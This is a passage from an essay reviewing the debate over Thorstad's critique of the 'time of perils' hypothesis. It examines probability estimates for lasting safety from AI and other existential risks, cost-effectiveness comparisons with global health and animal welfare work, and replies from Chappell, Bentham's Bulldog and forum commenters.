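The AI would also have to resist tampering and keep its goals from drifting over many generations of systems. It only has to fail very rarely for the argument to work, though, rather than succeed "indefinitely". If each failure caused extinction, a failure rate of 1% per century would be as bad as the floor in Muñoz Morán's scenarios, while a rate of 0.01% would make reaching safety about a hundred times as valuable. Unknown dangers likewise only have to be very rare or come with enough warning for the AI to deal with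 them. But nobody has evidence that could distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.01% for a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, and past experience can't rule out a danger that depends on a future invention.

### Multiplying the premises

If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, the probability that they are all true is the product of their separate probabilities. This is about 0.0004% if each premise has a probability of 50%, 0.56% at 75%, and 15% at 90%. With only the four main claims, 50% each gives 6%. Someone who is unsure of every claim and gives each one 50% could therefore arrive at 6% or 0.0004%, depending only on how finely they divide the argument.

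Bernard gives the products for 50% and 75% in a footnote, but concedes that they should mean little to the reader and that the calculation is open to the multiple stage fallacy. This means splitting a claim into many steps and giving each a middling probability, without asking how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true. For example, an AI that can prevent wars and pandemics can probably stop a misaligned rival too.

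The chance that all the premises are true depends heavily on how correlated they are. Suppose each of the five premises about lasting safety has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that aligned AI turns out to be extremely capable and reliable, and that each premise has a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is now about 30%.

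Some of the premises are also unnecessary. A reader pointed out that the argument works even if AI is the only significant risk, and Bernard agreed. Thorstad's models assume that value adds up across lives and that future lives count fully, so he and the pessimists agree on the last two premises. The future could be enormous even without digital minds. If each premise has a 75% probability, cutting the number of premises from 18 to 12 raises the product from 0.56% to about 3%.

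Multiplying the premises' probabilities also assumes that the value is zero if any premise is false, although many of the premises are matters of degree. If risk is 1% per century during a two-century time of perils instead of 20%, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 10v instead of 160v, which is much less but still far from zero.

Bernard concludes that a low credence in this version of the time of perils is reasonable, and that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%. His list of premises is a good guide to what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish that the probability is below 1%, and counting premises doesn't refute Shulman's estimate of more than 50% for lasting safety. Whether a credence that low would be enough to act on is a separate dispute.

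The evidence about AI in 2026 bears mainly on the first two premises. Bernard wrote in 2023 that capable agents might prove too difficult or expensive to build, and that laws or economic pressures might discourage companies from deploying them. Companies have since built such agents and deployed them widely, so these doubts are now much weaker. But if each premise has a probability of 75%, treating these two as certain raises the product of all the premises only from 0.56% to 1%. Today's systems provide almost no evidence about whether a future AI would stay aligned for thousands of years or prevent every other catastrophe. The new evidence therefore supports pessimism about the present more than hope of lasting safety, and Thorstad argues that a pessimist needs both.

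### Counting only the next few generations

Duffy's report avoids these questions by ignoring everyone who lives more than 120 to 180 years from now. It assumes that the population and quality of life stay about the same or rise slightly, and gives no value to animals when estimating the benefit of preventing extinction. Duffy then compares twelve hypothetical $100 million existential risk projects with work on global health and animal welfare.

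The basic arithmetic is simple. Eight billion people living for 150 years have 1.2 trillion years of life between them. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, saves 120 million of those years in expectation. If this costs a billion dollars, it comes to about 120 years of life per $1,000. Duffy's simulations also allow for the chance that a project does nothing or backfires. Their average results, in years of healthy life per $1,000, include these:

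| Use of the money | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Existential risk project that removes 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |
| Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens, low weight on hens' welfare | 73 |
| Existential risk project that removes 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Existential risk project that removes 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
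| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weights | 1,132 |

Duffy considers the first of these projects very plausible and the last possible but optimistic. A project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The comparison with hens depends mostly on how much their welfare counts.

AI safety work could therefore be an excellent use of money without any assumption about the distant future. If AI poses a 10% risk over the period, a billion dollars would have to remove only 0.15% of that risk to reach Duffy's threshold of 1.5 basis points. At a P(doom) of 90%, it would have to remove less than 0.02%. Thorstad's result is compatible with this, since high risk may rule out astronomical value and still leave AI safety competitive with the best charities. The value of the present century, v, is about 800 billion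 years of life, so even in the Simple Model a relative cut in risk of 0.01% is worth 80 million years. At a cost of a billion dollars, this is 80 years per $1,000, about four times the figure for bed nets.

Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars removes, and this is the model's weak point. Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses, and the model assumes that every project does more good than harm on average. That assumption matters a great deal to people who are averse to making things worse. If a project has a 45% chance of increasing the risk when it has any effect, even a slight aversion to doing harm makes it worse than doing nothing. Projects with only a 10% chance of backfiring remain worthwhile under mild aversion.

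Eli Lifland had similarly found in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that existential risk work is roughly as cost-effective as the alternatives if future people don't count. A comment on the piece adds that the first billion dollars probably achieves 10 to 100 times as much as later donations. If so, a project that would have produced 844 healthy years per $1,000 at first might now produce between 8 and 84, which would again be close to the cost-effectiveness of bed nets.

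### Reception

Readers on the forum were mostly enthusiastic. One thought Bernard's report undercut the belief in overwhelming value that had drawn many effective altruists to longtermism, the view that the best actions are often best because of their effects on the far future. The reader also asked whether the team planned to put even rough numbers on the premises.

The blogger Jack Malde gave a longer assessment in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence: The Good and the Gaps* (JKM 2023). Malde was persuaded that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if several contentious conditions hold, perhaps including fast growth, few dangerous periods and interventions with lasting effects. Malde still preferred to maximise expected value and would keep recommending existential risk work, though "with a bit more trepidation".

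The main gap JKM identified is that the models cover only extinction. Humanity has to avoid extinction every year, but other outcomes might last once they occur. If the first very powerful AI fixes the values that govern the future, people may have only one chance to influence those values. The creation of conscious AI systems might similarly determine how well such beings live for a very long time. JKM wanted Rethink Priorities to look for specific interventions with such lasting effects instead of modelling existential risk reduction in general.

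This is a reasonable criticism, but better values are worth little if everyone dies a few centuries later, as JKM acknowledges. So the case for shaping AI values also depends on a time of perils, unless the AI systems that carry those values can survive the catastrophes that would kill humans.

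## How small a probability of lasting safety is enough

Many longtermists would act even on a credence as low as Bernard's. They reply to Thorstad that lasting safety doesn't have to be likely, because a small chance of a vast future can be worth more than a near certainty of a short one.

The vaster the future, the smaller the chance of lasting safety can be. Thorstad's usual case has 20% risk for two centuries and a 10% cut in this century's risk. If risk never falls, the cut is worth about 0.1v. The table shows how much the chance of lasting safety adds to that value for three versions of the safe future. The last column assumes the kind of growth Xu described, with each safe century worth a billion times as much as the present one.

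| Probability of lasting safety | Post-peril risk of 0.01%, constant value | A billion years without risk, constant value | A billion years without risk, 10⁹v per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 1,600v | 1.6 trillion v |
| One in a million | 0.00016v | 0.16v | 160 million v |
| One in 10¹⁰ | almost nothing | 0.000016v | 16,000v |
| One in 10¹⁵ | almost nothing | almost nothing | 0.16v |

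A 1% credence in lasting safety is not enough for astronomical value if the safe future resembles the best case in Thorstad's table. A credence of one in a million would be enough, but only if value also grows enormously.

### What Thorstad granted in 2022

A reader of the 2022 forum post asked what the model would imply if the time of perils hypothesis had only a small chance of being true. Thorstad had four answers, though he agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version, with a very short perilous period and very low risk afterwards, would give astronomical value on many assumptions.

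Thorstad replied that this is not the only objection longtermists face, and the discounts add up. He also said that the form of the hypothesis matters, since risk might fall but later rise again, and that longtermists still owe an argument for whatever probability they need. He thought the prior probability, which a person should assign before hearing any arguments, was very low, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, soon drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever. Without an argument, he said, you might not give such a claim even one chance in a billion.

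The last answer met the most resistance. One commenter listed four possibilities:

1. Risk is not high this century.
2. Risk has always been high.
3. Risk has risen recently and will stay high.
4. Risk has risen recently and will fall again.

Pessimists have already rejected the first. The second is almost impossible to reconcile with our existence, since a species facing 20% risk per century would have about one chance in 10²⁹¹ of lasting 300,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. The commenter saw no reason to favor a permanent rise in risk so strongly that a temporary one gets a probability below 10%. Most of what is surprising about a temporary rise is the claim that risk is high now, which pessimists already accept.

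Another commenter replied that a quick fall to very low risk is only a small part of the fourth possibility. If risk oscillates or wanders at random, its long-run average may well stay high. If it rarely changes, the present level will probably persist. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation and suggested that priors alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but not much more.

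This seems about right for the claim that risk will fall, but the version of the claim that yields astronomical value requires more. The commenter compared existential risk with personal dangers such as infections and Russian roulette. People rarely face a one-in-four chance of death repeatedly, but those who survive a danger rarely end up much safer than before. If existential risk only fell back to Ord's figure for natural risks, the cut would be worth 160v, or 16v at a credence of 10%. A much larger value would require either growth or a level of safety that humanity has never had.

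A reader also offered Thorstad a bet. Thorstad had used 10⁻⁵ as an example of a possible credence in the time of perils hypothesis, and the reader thought it badly miscalibrated. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if his credence in the hypothesis rose above 50% within ten years, and would otherwise win $1. A rational person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. Someone with a credence of 10⁻⁵ should therefore expect at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending up above 50%. At those odds, the $1 prize is about 25 times what would make the bet fair.

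Another reader objected that Thorstad might change his mind for cultural reasons. The bet also doesn't directly test his claim about priors, since he might give the hypothesis a tiny probability before hearing the arguments and a larger one afterwards. But the bet is a reasonable challenge to anyone who still puts the probability at 10⁻⁵ after hearing them.

### The search for a standard reply

Three years later, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, David Mathers (2025) asked the forum whether any leading organisation or longtermist had answered Thorstad properly. Mathers noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had committed fully to AI risk, partly for longtermist reasons, and Mathers saw little point in soliciting serious criticism and then ignoring it.

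The most popular answer came from Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. He wrote that, as far as he could see, earlier work had already refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism. His worked example, though, was a different paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that far-future effects decide what is best in relatively few situations. Trammell replied that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already made a case for donating to asteroid monitoring. If donating to it does more than twice as much good in the long term as donating to the best global health charity does in the short term, he argued, longtermism holds whenever someone is deciding where to give a dollar.

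That may be a good answer to *The Scope of Longtermism*, but it doesn't show that existential risk will fall. One reader pointed out that asteroid monitoring looks much less valuable if AI poses a high risk in the next few decades. On the time of perils, Trammell mentioned only an objection he had emailed to Thorstad, who had been too busy to consider it. Later in the thread, Trammell softened his position, agreeing that a response had become worthwhile and that some of the newer arguments were novel. He thought the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had moved on to questions closer to AI, mainly because AI was progressing so fast.

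Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed to Shulman's comment as the answer on lasting safety and argued similarly that a huge future population is not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no organised group clearly opposes it. Leonard Dung suggested a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Tarsney finds the case for longtermism robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. For others it may depend on plausible but uncertain empirical claims. A commenter called JWS answered no, if the question was whether any major publication since Thorstad's had responded to him.

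JWS seems to have been right. Shulman's comment is a short list of reasons, Tarsney's paper is older than the blog posts Mathers asked about, and Rethink Priorities worked out what the hypothesis would be worth without estimating how likely it is.

### Chappell's case for ruling high stakes in

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gave the small-probability reply its most general form. People are uncertain which model of the future is correct. If they give 99% of their credence to low-stakes models and 1% to a model with extremely high stakes, the stakes are still high in expectation, unless some other possibility cancels them out.

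For example, suppose you are 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% forever, and give a 1% chance to it vanishing for a billion years after two centuries. If every century has the same value v, the 10% cut is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 160,000v in the second, so its expected value is about 1,600v. Becoming 99.5% sure of the first case would only halve that. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely, and Chappell thinks Thorstad hasn't done this.

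In the abstract of the 2022 working paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* is more cautious, calling the hypothesis "not well supported" and the three arguments for it "inconclusive". Chappell is right that none of these judgements is enough, because a hypothesis can be probably false and still supply nearly all of the expected value. Thorstad had made this point on the forum in 2022, but a reader who went back to the paper agreed that it isn't explicit there.

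One commenter objected that everyone has to be overconfident about something. Giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds absurdly confident, but giving it 10% also requires thinking that the risk in some distant century, if humanity gets that far, could well be almost nil. Chappell suggested that risk might be one in a thousand in the 50th century and halve every century after that. The commenter pointed out that it would then be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th.

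The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that a much slower decline is enough. If the risk in century n is proportional to 1/n, the chance of surviving to century n can also be roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over all future centuries is infinite, so humanity's expected lifetime is infinite too.

This may have conceded too much, because the sum grows extremely slowly. If the risk in century n is 1/(n + 4), it starts at 20%, and humanity can expect to survive only about 58 more centuries out of the next billion years. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.5v. If the risk is 1/(2n + 3), it also starts at 20% but is half as high in the long run, and the cut is worth about 210v. But the commenter argued partly that survival is evidence that risk was low all along, and if that is the only reason to expect lower risk later, the cut is still worth 0.1v.

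Another critic thought Chappell had assumed that high-stakes models get enough weight to matter. People tend to give every model non-negligible weight, however extreme its predictions. If someone unsure whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance gives the two wrong answers, 20 and 200, a weight of just 3.3% each, their average exponent is about 9, which is absurd. Chappell replied that he reasons similarly about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment. He thinks the size of the promise makes it proportionately less credible, but he finds lasting safety much more credible than the mugger's promise.

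### Bentham's Bulldog's numbers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog added numbers to the same reply that December in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). The post responds to Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which argues that longtermists often ignore the other risks humanity would still face and overestimate how many people will live in the future.

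Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together, these chances make preventing a catastrophe 100 times less valuable than if both were certain. Now suppose there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That is 10⁴⁸ people in expectation, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ adds 10²⁸ people, or 10²⁶ after dividing by 100. If humanity also has only a 1% chance of trying to create as many people as possible, the gain is still 10²⁴ people.

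The arithmetic is correct, but Bentham's Bulldog gives little support for either 10% figure beyond suggesting that very advanced AI might eliminate extinction risk. One commenter said that the case for reducing risk had quietly come to rely on a technology that could remove every other danger, which many people, including funders, find much harder to believe than the claim that some technologies are dangerous.

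Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a large payoff can't be cancelled by assuming that its probability shrinks in proportion to its size, because any doubt about that assumption brings the large expected value back. A commenter replied that, in ordinary life, bigger promised rewards usually do come with lower expected payoffs. The same commenter noted that the post's appeal to infinite value no longer favours reducing risk if there is some chance of an infinitely valuable future whatever we do, because every option then has infinite expected value.

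### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad replied to both writers on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He had argued that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. In his view, neither writer disputes either claim. Both assign the hypothesis a probability that isn't tiny and argue that longtermism needs nothing more.

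Thorstad first objects that anyone can do this with any claim. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward gives people reason to believe in God. Critics answered that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He says the right response is to argue that this future is implausible, not to name an equally good one that cancels it out, and that the time of perils needs the same scrutiny.

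His second complaint is that most detailed stories about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because at most one of them can come true. The versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine several claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low without exception for a million years or more. Longtermists then add huge growth in population and welfare. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

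That last point is true of any single detailed story, but the time of perils is a broad class of them. Each of a million equally likely futures would have a one-in-a-million chance, yet risk could still fall to almost nothing in a tenth of them. A commenter added that people generally want to survive, so they will try to lower risk, whereas hardly anybody wants a time of carols. These are good reasons not to treat the two as equally improbable, but they don't show that risk would stay low for a million years, which is the hardest part of the hypothesis to support.

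Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said his post explained how expected value works under uncertainty and used the 1% figure only as an illustration for readers with similar priors. His exception for possibilities that cancel out already covered cases like the time of carols, and he had written that people may assign vanishingly low credences if they sincerely think them warranted. He also denied that his own priors need extensive defence while Thorstad's don't. In his view, Thorstad is the one making an extreme assumption, by all but ruling out interstellar settlement within two millennia.

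Thorstad responded that academic readers already know uncertainty matters. He doesn't state his own probabilities in papers because the arguments there don't support a particular number. He had called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive to let readers decide how weak it was.

Chappell makes the stronger case about his own post, since it doesn't depend on 1% being the right figure. The charge applies better to Bentham's Bulldog. But even if everything in Chappell's post is right, it doesn't establish how likely lasting safety is, which is the question Thorstad wants longtermists to argue about.

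### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad's other answer is that longtermists can't keep making this reply. He calls his strategy shedding zeroes, and develops it in a book manuscript, *Beyond longtermism*. Instead of looking for one decisive objection, he raises many, and each removes some orders of magnitude from the estimated value of longtermist work. The table follows the example he gave in 2022, which starts with longtermist work being 10¹⁵ times better than the best alternative:

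| Doubt | Discount | Advantage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk may never fall to a lasting low level | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Another moral theory may be correct | 10⁻¹ | 10⁹ |
| The future may be bad | 10⁻¹ | 10⁸ |

After all three discounts, longtermist work is still a hundred million times better. Applying Bentham's Bulldog's 1% for a very large population as well reduces that to a million. So the strategy needs many more objections or larger discounts. One of the hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical quoted its episode *#18 David Thorstad* in Mathers's thread. In that episode, Thorstad described audiences who readily gave up eight orders of magnitude for doubts about population and nine for the time of perils. Together, those concessions would turn an advantage of 10¹⁵ into a hundredfold disadvantage.

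The discounts matter even more to philosophers who think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities rather than simply maximise expected value. Thorstad cites thresholds proposed by Condorcet (about 10⁻⁵), Borel (10⁻⁶) and Bradley Monton (5 × 10⁻¹⁶). Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a 10⁻⁵ chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is far above Monton's threshold. But if lasting safety also has a probability of only 10⁻⁵, the chance that the spending secures a long future is 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying by a 10⁻⁶ chance of an enormous population would bring it to 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold.

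Other moral duties also raise the probability of lasting safety that is needed. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high and no serious moral constraint prevents it. That argument requires longtermist work to be much better than the alternatives, not just slightly better, so it fails before the advantage of longtermist work disappears entirely.

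As with Bernard's premises, multiplying the discounts is correct only if each one takes account of the others. Suppose lasting safety and an enormous future population each have a probability of 10⁻⁵. If they are independent, an advantage of 10¹⁵ falls to 10⁵. But an AI that could prevent every catastrophe could probably also help people settle space and create digital minds. If the probability of an enormous population is 10% once lasting safety has arrived, the advantage falls only to 10⁹.

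Thorstad makes the same point against other people's estimates. In a footnote to *Three mistakes*, he criticises a model of biological risk for estimating the number of catastrophes separately from the number of future lives at stake. He writes that the two have to be modelled together, because riskier futures contain fewer expected lives. His own discounts need the same treatment, though the correction won't always help longtermists. Anyone who thinks risk is high because technology keeps creating new dangers has less reason to expect lasting safety.
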